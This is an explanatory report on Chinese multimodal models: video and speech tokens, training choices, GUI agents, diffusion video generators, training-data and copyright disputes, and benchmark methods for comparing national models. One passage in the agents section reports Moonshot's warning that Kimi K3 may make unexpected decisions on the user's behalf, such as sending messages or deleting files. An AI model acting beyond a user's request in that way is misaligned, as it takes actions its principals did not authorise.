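K3 uses the same encoder for video as for photographs. It takes up to four frames together, lets patches attend to the others in their own frame and to patches in the other frames, and then pools the four frames into one. For a one-minute clip at 896 by 504 pixels, with the software sampling two frames a second, the count is:

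tokens = (120 / 4) × (504 / 28) × (896 / 28) = 30 × 18 × 32 = 17,280

The frame rate here is an assumption, and the user can change it. At one frame a second, the clip needs half as many tokens. Without pooling, the clip would need 69,120 tokens. At two frames a second, each group spans about two seconds. Pooling preserves the order of events within those two seconds only if the attention between frames has already encoded it in the patches' numbers. Moonshot says this attention helps with fast motion.

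An hour of such video comes to 1,036,800 tokens, slightly more than K3's limit of about a million. K3's predecessor had a limit of only 256,000. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot tested that model on long videos by feeding in more than 2,000 frames. That left at most about 520 tokens for each group of four, so the frames must have been rather small. The model still scored 75.9% on LVBench, a test of questions about long videos, against 63.6% for Qwen3-VL.

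Long sequences also take a lot of computation. In ordinary attention the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a video roughly quadruples that part of the work. Alibaba describes a way to reduce this in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), its report on a model released in September 2026 that takes in text, images, sound and video. Some of the model's layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of the full history. In the others, a small component called the indexer scores blocks of earlier tokens and picks the relevant ones, and attention covers only the tokens in those blocks. Alibaba first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to choose the blocks that full attention had weighted most, then switched off full attention in those layers.

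K3 also relies on a running summary, which Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention, with ordinary attention layers in between. Each block of layers can draw selectively on the results of earlier blocks. Moonshot estimates that these and other changes, including a mixture of experts that activates 16 of 896 experts, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into ability.

Alibaba's newest model can save computation on a long film by working as an agent, meaning that it plans steps and calls software tools. It first skims the film, then requests only the stretches of picture or sound relevant to the question. It can also hand parts of the search to copies of itself.

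### Adding vision to a finished model, or training on both

Alibaba built Qwen3-VL by the add-on route. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a vision encoder, a small merging network and a language model taken from the existing Qwen3 text family. The largest version has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. Shanghai AI Laboratory's largest InternVL3.5 model is of similar size, with 241 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *InternVL3.5*).

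The Qwen3.8-Omni report describes this route in detail. Alibaba started from a finished language model, Qwen3.8-Next, and froze it. It trained the projectors and then the encoders until their output suited the frozen model. An untrained projector produces noise, and an unfrozen language model would learn to adapt to it. Alibaba then unfroze everything and trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, of which 1.1 trillion were plain text and 0.7 trillion were sound. The rest were images and video, including some video with sound.

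The resulting model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, seems to have kept its text ability. It beat its sibling Qwen3.8-Flash on six of nine tests of coding, office work and general knowledge and lost on the other three, with scores never more than 1.4 points apart. The Qwen3-VL report likewise claims that its models match or beat comparable text-only Qwen models in several cases. These results give little support to the old worry that a model must give up some skill with words to gain skill with pictures, although the developers chose the tests.

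"Native" training mixes images and text during pre-training. Moonshot tested when to introduce images by training models on the same number of image tokens and the same number of text tokens, with images making up 10% of the total. One model got 10% images from the start. Another got only text for the first half of training, then 20% images. The last got only text for the first 80%, then 50% images.

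| Images begin after | Share of images from then on | Image knowledge | Image reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| 50% | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Starting early beat starting late on all six measures. The gain was 4.8 points in reasoning about images and 4.2 in reading text from them, but less than a point in text reasoning and code. Moonshot gives one score per cell without a margin of error, so the small differences may be due to chance. The share of images also changes with the starting time, so it is impossible to tell which of the two matters.

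Moonshot calls K2.5 a native multimodal model, but did not train it using the approach in the table's best-scoring row. Moonshot began joint training from a nearly finished K2, a text model that had processed about 15 trillion tokens, and continued for another 15 trillion. Counting both stages, images entered about halfway through. Reusing K2 presumably saved Moonshot a lot of computation, but the table suggests that it lowered scores by a few points.

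Before K3, Moonshot started its encoders from SigLIP, a Google model trained to match pictures with texts, much as WenLan was. Shanghai AI Laboratory still uses matching for *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a scientific model whose encoder learned from about 300 million captioned images in English and Chinese. For K3, Moonshot started the encoder from random numbers and trained it together with the language model, using only next-token prediction. According to *Kimi K3*, an encoder that started from SigLIP kept producing sudden jumps in the size of the training corrections, which can ruin a long run. The new encoder trained smoothly and did as well as the SigLIP-based one on vision tests. A developer with less mixed data than Moonshot might not get the same result.

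Native training can leave chips idle. Pictures vary greatly in size, so the chips that handle the start of the network get uneven amounts of work and the others wait for them. For K2.5, Moonshot put a copy of the small vision encoder on every chip, spread the pictures evenly, and then ran the language model as if it were training on text. Training then ran at 90% of the speed of text-only training. Qwen reports nearly 100% for its Qwen3.5 models, which also mix image and text tokens early.

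The two kinds of data can also help each other after pre-training. When Moonshot trained K2.5 on worked examples, it left out images. The examples showed the model handling picture files with short Python programs, for instance turning a picture black and white to count the objects in it. K2.5 then did much better on visual tasks than a version trained on examples with images, probably because good examples with images are scarce. But it sometimes ignored the picture it was given, so Moonshot followed up with reinforcement learning on problems that require looking at the picture.

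After this visual training, K2.5's text scores rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with about 12,000 questions, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The gain on GPQA Diamond is only four questions, but the gain on MMLU-Pro is about 200, too many to be luck. Moonshot takes this as evidence that visual training improves text ability. But it compared the model only with the version from before this training, and the same amount of extra training on text might have helped as much or more.

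Baidu has gone furthest in handling every kind of data with one network. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that takes in and produces text, images, video and sound by predicting one token after another. Its experts are shared across all kinds of data, so the router may send a word and a piece of sound to the same expert. The same training run also yields smaller models, with fewer layers or fewer experts, for customers who have less memory or need faster answers. *InternVL-U* (2026) similarly combines understanding, generating and editing images.

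The word "native" therefore covers both K3, whose encoder was trained together with its language model, and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which Alibaba calls native even though it started as a finished language model and had new encoders added later.

### Sound and speech

Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash turns a minute of speech into 375 tokens. The software first converts the recording to 16,000 measurements a second, or 960,000 numbers. Every 10 milliseconds it takes a slice 25 milliseconds long and measures the strength of the sound in 128 bands of pitch. The result is a mel spectrogram, a chart of sound with time along one side and pitch along the other, and for one minute it has 6,000 columns. The sound encoder then shortens the chart in time by a factor of 16:

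tokens per second = 100 / 16 = 6.25

Each token covers 160 milliseconds of sound, about the length of a short syllable. The minute of video above therefore takes about 46 times as many tokens as a minute of sound. As with pictures, a projector converts the encoder's output for the language model.

Alibaba trained this encoder on recordings in more than 20 languages, about 70% of them in Chinese or English. It generated the target transcripts with its own speech-recognition model, which avoids paying people to transcribe, but the encoder may learn that model's mistakes.

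A second encoder handles recordings made with several microphones. A sound from the left reaches the left microphone slightly earlier and louder, and the encoder keeps these differences between channels, which carry information about where a sound comes from and how it moves. Its tokens get position codes like those of patches in a video frame, so tokens from the same moment share a time but have different places. All sound and picture tokens then go into the sequence in time order, with written timestamps, so the sound of a door closing is next to the frames that show it.

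Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash improves most on Alibaba's previous model of this kind, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, in conversations with several people. In a test on recorded Chinese meetings, the previous model was wrong about who was speaking for 88.1% of the time, and the new one for 3.4%. Older meeting software uses separate programs to recognise words, align them and separate the speakers, and errors accumulate from one program to the next. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash does all of this in one model and can also use the picture to work out who is talking.

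The new model is slightly worse at plain transcription. Its error rate rose from 7.2% to 9.3% across 60 languages, and from 3.7% to 4.8% on Chinese recordings from the internet. Alibaba estimates that it cuts the price of processing an hour of sound by more than 98%, which may justify some loss of accuracy on this easier task.

Omni models use a second network to speak. Alibaba calls it the Talker and calls the language model described so far the Thinker. The Thinker produces the answer as text. The Talker uses the Thinker's output to predict a sequence of codes for short pieces of sound, much as M6 predicted codes for pieces of a picture, and a decoder turns the codes into a sound wave. The Talker can begin before the Thinker has finished, which helps in conversation because people notice even a short pause. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash accepts speech in 113 languages and Chinese dialects but speaks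 only 36. Its published audio scores are based on written answers to spoken input, so they do not measure the quality of its voice.

Alibaba also asked the model to improve a small speech model's recognition of the Sichuan dialect within 12 hours. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash chose a test set, processed samples of the recordings to find typical errors, and built 3,413 training examples over four rounds. The small model's character error rate fell from 25.79% to 15.30%. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash used scores on the same test set to decide which changes to keep, so the improvement on new recordings is probably somewhat smaller.

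### Reading screens and clicking

A model that can take in a screenshot can operate a computer. Software sends the model the task and a screenshot, and the model outputs an action, such as clicking at a given point or typing some text. The software carries out the action and sends a new screenshot, and this repeats until the model marks the task as finished.

A 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screenshot takes about 2,700 tokens at K3's settings, so a 50-step task with one screenshot per step uses about 135,000 tokens if the software keeps them all. Shrinking the screenshots would save tokens, but many icons are only about 20 pixels wide, already narrower than the area one token covers.

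Finding the right point requires training of its own, which developers call grounding. K3's pre-training data included pictures paired with positions, some in pixels and some as fractions of the picture's width and height, which stay valid when the picture is resized. For K2.5, Moonshot added screenshots of computer desktops to pre-training and then used reinforcement learning with rewards for partial success. If the model must draw a box around a button, the reward depends on:

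overlap = area shared by the two boxes / area covered by either box

Suppose a button is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the model draws a box of the right size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the overlap is 3,200 / 4,800, or 0.67. When the model has to name a single point, the reward shrinks smoothly with the distance from the target. If the reward only separated hits from misses, the model would learn nothing from a near miss.

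On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, K2.5 completed 63.3% of tasks using only the screen, mouse and keyboard. Qwen3-VL, which was a few months older, completed 38.1% in the same comparison. On AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in phone apps, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash completed 101 (87.1%) and Qwen3.8-Flash 98 (84.5%), so the two are about equal. Both are ahead of the earlier Qwen3.7-Plus, which completed 94.

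Developers increasingly design their models around this kind of work. Z.ai, for example, subtitled its April report *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) "Toward a Native Foundation Model for Multimodal Agents". K3 writes the code for a game or web page, runs it, and uses screenshots of the result to correct what looks wrong. Moonshot also had it edit 56 clips into a promotional video, with the cuts matched to the music.

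Sound and video are harder to use in this way because most agent software passes only text and still images to the model. Alibaba has published free plug-ins to add support for both.

Moonshot warns that K3 may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when a request is unclear or a small problem comes up. The company attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks, and advises developers to write explicit limits into the model's instructions. Such decisions are more serious when an agent can click than when it only answers questions, because a wrong click may send a message or delete a file.

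## How do Chinese models generate images and video?

Kimi K3 accepts images as input but cannot generate them. Chinese models that do generate images mainly use one of two methods. They can generate image tokens one after another from a fixed list, as CogView did, or they can use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The best-known Chinese video generators, ByteDance's Seedance and Kling from the short-video company Kuaishou, use diffusion.

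### One token after another

BAAI has used the first method in its Emu models since Emu3 in 2024. The latest one it has described in detail has 34 billion parameters (*Emu3.5*, 2025).

As in CogView, a separate network translates between pixels and codes. In Emu3.5 each code covers 16 by 16 pixels and comes from a list of 131,072, so a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 codes. Emu3 needed four times as many. The codes share a vocabulary with 151,854 text tokens, so at any position the model can output either a piece of a word or a piece of a picture. It trains on the usual next-token loss, with image codes weighted half as much as text tokens so that they don't dominate training.

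Each code is one of 131,072 entries and takes 17 bits, so the whole picture fits in about 2.2 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes of raw pixels. The rebuilt picture loses detail, most obviously in small print and faces. BAAI therefore offers a second decoder, a diffusion model that rebuilds the picture from the same codes at twice the resolution.

Generating images this way is also slow, because the network must run 1,024 times to produce 1,024 codes. After training Emu3.5, BAAI adapted it to predict all of an image's codes together and correct them over several rounds. This made generating each image about 20 times faster, with no loss of quality in BAAI's tests.

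Video is harder still. Emu3.5 can handle 32,768 tokens at once, enough for 32 frames of 1,024 tokens each, or a little over a second of film. So it generates only occasional keyframes, and a separate diffusion model fills in the motion between them.

### Removing noise

A diffusion model learns from pictures that the training software has damaged. The software treats a clean image or video as a long list of numbers and mixes in random noise, where t is the share of noise, between 0 and 1:

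mixture = (1 − t) × clean + t × noise

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and predicts the difference between the noise and the clean numbers. This is the variant that ByteDance describes in *Seedance 1.0* (2025):

loss = average of [prediction − (noise − clean)]²

Suppose one number in the clean video is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.2, and the right prediction is −1.2. To generate a video, the software starts from pure noise and repeats one small correction:

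new mixture = mixture − step × prediction

If the network's prediction were perfect, a single step of 0.5 would take the 0.2 back to 0.8, but real predictions are imperfect. At the start, many different videos could match the noise, so the network's best guess is a blurry average of them. After a small step, fewer videos fit and the next guess is sharper. All parts of the picture appear together, and a bigger picture doesn't in itself require more steps, though each step takes more computation.

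A large, long video repeats itself a lot, so a given amount of noise hides less of it. ByteDance therefore trains on such videos with heavier noise.

### A five-second clip

ByteDance published more about the design of Seedance 1.0 than about its successors, so it is the best version to follow from start to finish. Suppose a user asks for a five-second video of a tortoise walking into water, at 24 frames a second and 864 by 480 pixels.

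ByteDance trained Seedance on long, detailed captions, but users write short requests, so a language model first expands each request into the style of the captions. ByteDance built this rewriter from Qwen2.5-14B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models.

The video model works in a compressed form called the latent space. During training, an encoder turns each block of 4 frames by 16 by 16 pixels, which is 3,072 colour values, into 48 numbers, a reduction of 64 times. Unlike Emu's codes, these are ordinary numbers and not entries from a list. The first frame gets a layer of its own, so 121 frames make 31 layers:

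tokens = 31 × (480 / 16) × (864 / 16) = 31 × 30 × 54 = 50,220

Many video models then group neighbouring cells into patches. Seedance skips this step because each cell is already a patch of space and time. When a user asks for a new clip, there is no video to compress, so the software fills the 50,220 cells with noise.

A language model converts the expanded request into text tokens, which join the visual tokens. If the user supplies a photograph as the opening frame, the software compresses it and attaches it to the noise in the first layer, with a mask marking that frame as given. Without a photograph, it attaches zeros. The same network can therefore make images from text, and video from text or a photograph.

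The network then removes the noise. Ordinary attention over the whole clip would involve about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens per layer. To reduce this, Seedance alternates between spatial and temporal layers. In spatial layers, a visual token attends only to its own frame and the text, which leaves about 81 million pairs of visual tokens. In temporal layers, it attends across frames, but only within a small window of the picture. The temporal layers don't use the text.

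Much of the computing needed to generate an image or video depends on the number of steps. Developers reduce it by distilling the model into a copy that needs fewer steps. In *Kling-Omni*, Chen, Ci and colleagues (2025) at Kuaishou cut the number of network runs per video from 150 to 10. ByteDance made Seedance 1.0 more than ten times faster through distillation and engineering, and the model could then generate a five-second clip at its highest resolution in 41.4 seconds on Nvidia's L20 chip.

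The first diffusion model produces only a 480-line video. A second, which began as a copy of the first, uses this video as a guide and adds detail up to 1,080 lines. A decoder then turns the latent numbers into pixels. Kling-Omni has a similar enlarging stage.

### Sound and reference material

Kuaishou at first generated sound with a separate model. *Kling-Foley* (2025) describes a diffusion model that generates audio to fit an existing video, so the sound has to match lip movements that are already fixed.

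In ByteDance's *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), the network has one branch for the picture and one for the sound. A joint module passes information between them while both are still noisy, so a syllable and the matching mouth shape can form together.

Seedance 2.0, released in February 2026, also accepts sound and video as input. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives the limits as nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, with an output of 4 to 15 seconds. By July, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), Seedance 2.5 could generate 30 seconds of video at once from up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips. 杨's *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* reports that Kling 4.0 followed in the autumn, also with 30-second clips and with stereo sound. ByteDance may release Seedance 3.0 in late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release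 in late December* (2026).

Video models can accept a reference without following it closely. ByteDance had experts score models that were given an opening frame and a video whose motion they should copy. Seedance 2.0 scored 2.64 out of 5 for copying the motion and 2.71 for preserving the frame, while Kling 3 Omni scored 1.97 and 4.31. According to ByteDance, Kling keeps the first frame almost unchanged but then moves less convincingly, while Seedance moves more but drifts away from the photograph. Because ByteDance was testing its own model against rivals, Seedance's low scores are more informative than its many first places.

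### Joining understanding and generation

In most of these systems, one model interprets the request and another generates the image or video. In *Tele-Omni* (2026), a multimodal language model converts the user's request into control signals, and a diffusion model makes the video. The diffusion model receives the source video directly, because compressing a long clip into a few of the language model's tokens would lose too much information. In Kuaishou's *Kling-Avatar* (2025), a language model plans a rough "blueprint" video of a person speaking, and the generator then makes the detailed segments in parallel, guided by the blueprint's keyframes.

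In Kuaishou's Kling-Omni, a language model still rewrites the request, but the generator processes words, reference pictures and video in one shared space. Kuaishou says it hopes to build a system that reasons about a scene and, in the long run, simulates the world. In its examples, the system placed a person in front of the Eiffel Tower when given GPS coordinates, and changed the light and shadows on a mountain when given the instruction "6 hours later". But Kuaishou picked the examples, gave no success rate for them, and had not yet put these features in its public product. It also used a stronger language model for them, which may have done most of the reasoning.

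Kuaishou had human evaluators compare Kling-Omni blind with Google's Veo 3.1 at following reference images and with Runway's Aleph at editing, using its own test set of more than 500 cases. Kling-Omni did better on every measure. The results support the claim that one generator can do both jobs well, but have little bearing on reasoning.

BAAI is more ambitious, hoping that a single network trained with a single loss can learn how the world changes by predicting the next words and frames of long videos. *Emu3* (2024) reported that its model beat two specialized models, SDXL at making images and LLaVA-1.6 at answering questions about images. Emu3.5 roughly matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at making and editing images. It beat Google's model at stories and instructions that mix text with images, though software judged those comparisons.

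BAAI also reports that skills carried over between tasks when it post-trained one model on all of them. The model's skill at making and editing single pictures carried over to its illustrated stories, although it was also trained on examples of such stories. In the first stage of training, the loss kept falling on all nine held-out sets of examples, including those for types of task that were not in the training data.

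Emu3.5 is weaker evidence for the other hope, that learning to generate images helps a model understand. BAAI's main experiments test how well it produces outputs such as images, stories, step-by-step guides and imagined scenes. BAAI also started Emu3.5 from Alibaba's already trained Qwen3 language model, whereas it had trained Emu3 from scratch, so some of Emu3.5's knowledge of the world came from ordinary text training.

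### What the developers disclose about training data

BAAI discloses the most about its training data. It trained Emu3.5 on about 63 million videos averaging 6.5 minutes, some 790 years of footage. It lists the sources as open datasets, publicly available online videos and videos from partners, but doesn't name websites. Its software kept roughly one frame every four seconds and transcribed the speech, so each video became something like an illustrated transcript. The rest of the training data was about 500 million captioned images, 30 million captioned clips and 3 trillion tokens of text.

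ByteDance says that the videos for Seedance 1.0 came from "diverse public and licensed repositories", but it names no platform and gives no total. It says that software cut the videos into clips of at most 12 seconds, cropped out logos, watermarks and subtitles, and removed near-duplicates and pornographic or violent material. The watermarks suggest that a fair number of the videos had already been published. ByteDance describes the Seedance 1.5 pro data only in general terms, and its report on Seedance 2.0 is almost entirely an evaluation.

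Kuaishou is similarly vague about Kling-Omni's training data. It mentions real images and videos, "large-scale internet data mining", and artificial examples from its own models. It doesn't name its short-video app as a source.

ByteDance and Kuaishou run some of the largest short-video platforms in the world, which may help explain why their generators are good, and some of the connection is documented. ByteDance collected prompts from online users, had people pick the best and worst of the resulting videos, and trained reward models on those choices to improve Seedance 1.0. Its apps also bring in users. ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to its editing app CapCut, which has a reported 736 million monthly mobile users, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Kuaishou will keep two-thirds of Kling's equity after a funding round this autumn, according to The Standard's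 *Kuaishou's Kling AI unit completes a near 20 billion yuan funding round*.

The companies' technical reports neither confirm nor rule out training on users' own videos. Either company would have an obvious motive to use its own library, and "licensed" could well cover videos that users uploaded under an app's terms, but that is inference. Ma Shicong, an analyst quoted in the Shanghai government's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025), credits Kuaishou's long experience with video, livestreaming and algorithms, which is a point about skill rather than training data.

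Disney alleged in a February 2026 letter that ByteDance had supplied Seedance 2.0 with a pirated library of characters from Star Wars, Marvel and other franchises, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026). Other studios sent similar letters, and in March ByteDance paused the worldwide release, as people close to the company confirmed to Caixin (*ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute*, 2026). A model that can draw a character accurately has very probably trained on pictures of it, but this doesn't show where ByteDance got the pictures.

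### A voice from a photograph

Seedance 2.0 opened for public testing on 7 February 2026. Two days later Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese technology channel MediaStorm, demonstrated results he called "terrifying". When he uploaded a photograph of his face, the model produced speech nearly identical to his real voice, though he had given it no recording, as described in TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). It also recreated his office and showed him from behind, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*.

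ByteDance responded the same day by no longer accepting realistic photos or videos of people as references, because there was no separate voice feature to switch off. Its apps began to require users to record their face and voice before making a digital double of themselves. Sixth Tone describes the restriction as temporary.

Neither account explains how the model got the voice. The most likely explanation is that Pan's videos, or copies of them, were in the training data. He has published many videos of himself talking, and a model that learns picture and sound together could link his face to his voice. The office also suggests this, since a face gives few clues about the room a person works in. But the videos needn't have come from a ByteDance platform, because Pan also posts on Bilibili, a rival site. Alternatively, the model may have guessed a plausible voice for a man of his age and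 appearance, which happened to sound like him. Testing the model on many people, including some with no videos online, would distinguish between the two explanations.

If the link between face and voice is in the model's parameters, blocking uploads makes the link harder to access but doesn't remove it.

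## How is the distance between two countries' models measured?

Analysts have put Chinese models 3% behind American ones by comparing scores on one test, 460 points behind by using an index that combines many tests, and seven months behind by converting index points into time. Older comparisons used model size.

### Size

In October 2021 Alibaba announced M6-10T, a successor to M6 with 10 trillion parameters. That is about 57 times GPT-3's 175 billion, and the count itself is right. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, describe a network with 48 layers and 10,240 experts in each layer. Every expert consists mainly of two tables of learned numbers, each 1,024 by 9,984:

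parameters = 48 × 10,240 × 2 × 1,024 × 9,984 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹³

The amount of training was much less impressive. Alibaba used 512 Nvidia V100 chips for about ten days, or 864,000 seconds. A V100 performs at most about 125 trillion low-precision operations a second, which gives a ceiling:

training compute ≤ 512 × 864,000 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.5 × 10²² FLOP

Ding and Xiao put GPT-3's training compute at 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the total is about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly six times the upper bound for M6-10T. The real ratio was higher because M6-10T's first training stage used only 256 chips, and in the second stage the chips spent much of their time moving parameters in and out of slower memory.

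Ding and Xiao list 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for M6-10T, a tenth of the ceiling and one fifty-seventh of GPT-3's figure. That number is doubtful because their table gives the same one for M6-T, an earlier Alibaba model with a trillion parameters that was trained on 480 chips. Lin and colleagues don't publish a total that would confirm or correct it.

Alibaba's route to 10 trillion parameters also shows how little a parameter count can mean. In the first stage of training, all 48 layers shared the parameters of a single layer, so the model had only about 0.2 trillion. Alibaba then copied that layer 48 times and let the copies develop separately. The copying raised the parameter count almost 48-fold without changing the model's answers. A training step took 14 seconds before the copying and about 180 seconds after. At those speeds, completing 15,000 steps in ten days leaves time for only about 4,000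 of them on the full model.

M6-10T predicted text better than M6-T after the same number of training examples, but Lin and colleagues left open whether that would make it better at useful tasks. Their smaller experiments give some reason for doubt. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained by the same two-stage method predicted text about as well as an ordinary 350-million-parameter model and was slightly worse at summarising news.

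Parameter count was a reasonable measure in 2021, because dense models had been improving predictably as developers made them larger. Ding and Xiao treat it as a rough proxy for performance, but it works only if data and computation grow along with the parameters. Mixture-of-experts designs added parameters without a matching increase in data and computation, which led the press to overrate Wu Dao 2.0. According to Ding and Xiao, the race for size slowed after the British laboratory DeepMind published its Chinchilla model, which showed that more training data may matter as much as more parameters.

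Training compute is a better guide, but it can mislead too. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, from the American company xAI, took about seventy times as much computation to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, but the Qwen model scored higher on Epoch AI's index, 145.3 to 138.7. The Qwen model had the advantages of coming out a few months later and reasoning at length before it answers, which training compute doesn't measure.

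### Scores on one benchmark

Another way to measure the distance is to give both models the same test. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that uses LiveBench, a collection of tasks for language models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or about 3% of the higher score.

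The comparison shows that the two models do about equally well on LiveBench, not that one is 3% less capable. When a test becomes easy for all the leading models, their scores cluster near the top and the gap shrinks, even if the models are far apart on harder work. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, and this clustering may explain some of the fall.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the test. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had written for them. CAISI also tends to report lower scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, than other testers do for the same models, probably because it gives the models different instructions,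 tools and token budgets. A gap of a few points between scores from different testers therefore means little.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot AI reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twelve of the 35 tested vision and twelve tested work as an agent, while none tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long texts. A company with other priorities could have picked a different 35 and got a different tally. A count of wins also ignores the size of each lead, so half a point counts as much as thirty.

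### Votes

Arena, a public website, avoids fixed tests altogether. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings with a formula that chess players know as Elo:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. The formula is easier to read in odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or winning about 91% of votes. A 20-point lead means winning only 53%, so models next to each other on the leaderboard are often almost interchangeable.

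If model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, its odds are 1.5 to one, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. If B also wins 60% against model C, C is rated another 70 points lower. The formula then predicts odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for A against C, or 69% of votes, even if no user has ever seen A and C side by side. The software chooses the ratings for all models together so that these predictions fit the votes as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would not change them.

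Arena's users ask their own questions and vote on the answers, so a developer can't train on the test beforehand. The votes capture whether people like the answers, but people can only judge what they notice. In July 2026 Kimi K3 ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, which covers the part of a website that visitors see. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. A week after K3's release, British and American government testers found that it trailed the best American models in a simulated attack on a company's network. K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average and the best American models 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

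These findings are compatible. Most people can judge whether a web page looks good, but very few can judge a network attack. When both answers to an easy question are right, people vote mostly on taste. A country whose models are pleasant to use but weak at the hardest work will therefore look closer to the frontier on Arena than it is.

### Averages and item response theory

Combining many benchmarks makes the result less dependent on any one of them. The simplest way is to average them, and Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average for its index. According to scaling01, agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight, so the index is closer to a measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability.

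An index that averages several tests also changes when its tests change. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best Chinese model on the index in November was Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 47. The score was lower because Artificial Analysis had revised the index, not because Chinese models had become worse. Among other changes, it had added a test of how often models make things up. Scores from before and after such a revision can't be compared directly.

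Examiners have long had a similar problem, because students who sit different papers need comparable marks. Their solution is item response theory (IRT), which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI uses the simplest version, with models as students and benchmark tasks as questions:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It is 73% if ability is higher by 1 and 88% if ability is higher by 2.

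Software estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) from a large table of which models solved which tasks, by finding the values that make this table most probable. A task that only strong models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high θ. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests on Kimi K3, but they still placed it on their cybersecurity scale using a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than other models had.

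Under this formula, the odds of success are p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so the stronger model's odds are better by the same factor on every task. That is a strong assumption, but it lets a single number describe the gap. CAISI scales the result so that 400 points mean a factor of ten in the odds, as on Arena, though here the odds are of solving a task rather than beating another model.

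### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It ran the downloaded model on rented chips and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are kept private so that models can't train on them. One is PortBench, built by CAISI, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen.

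| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
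| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
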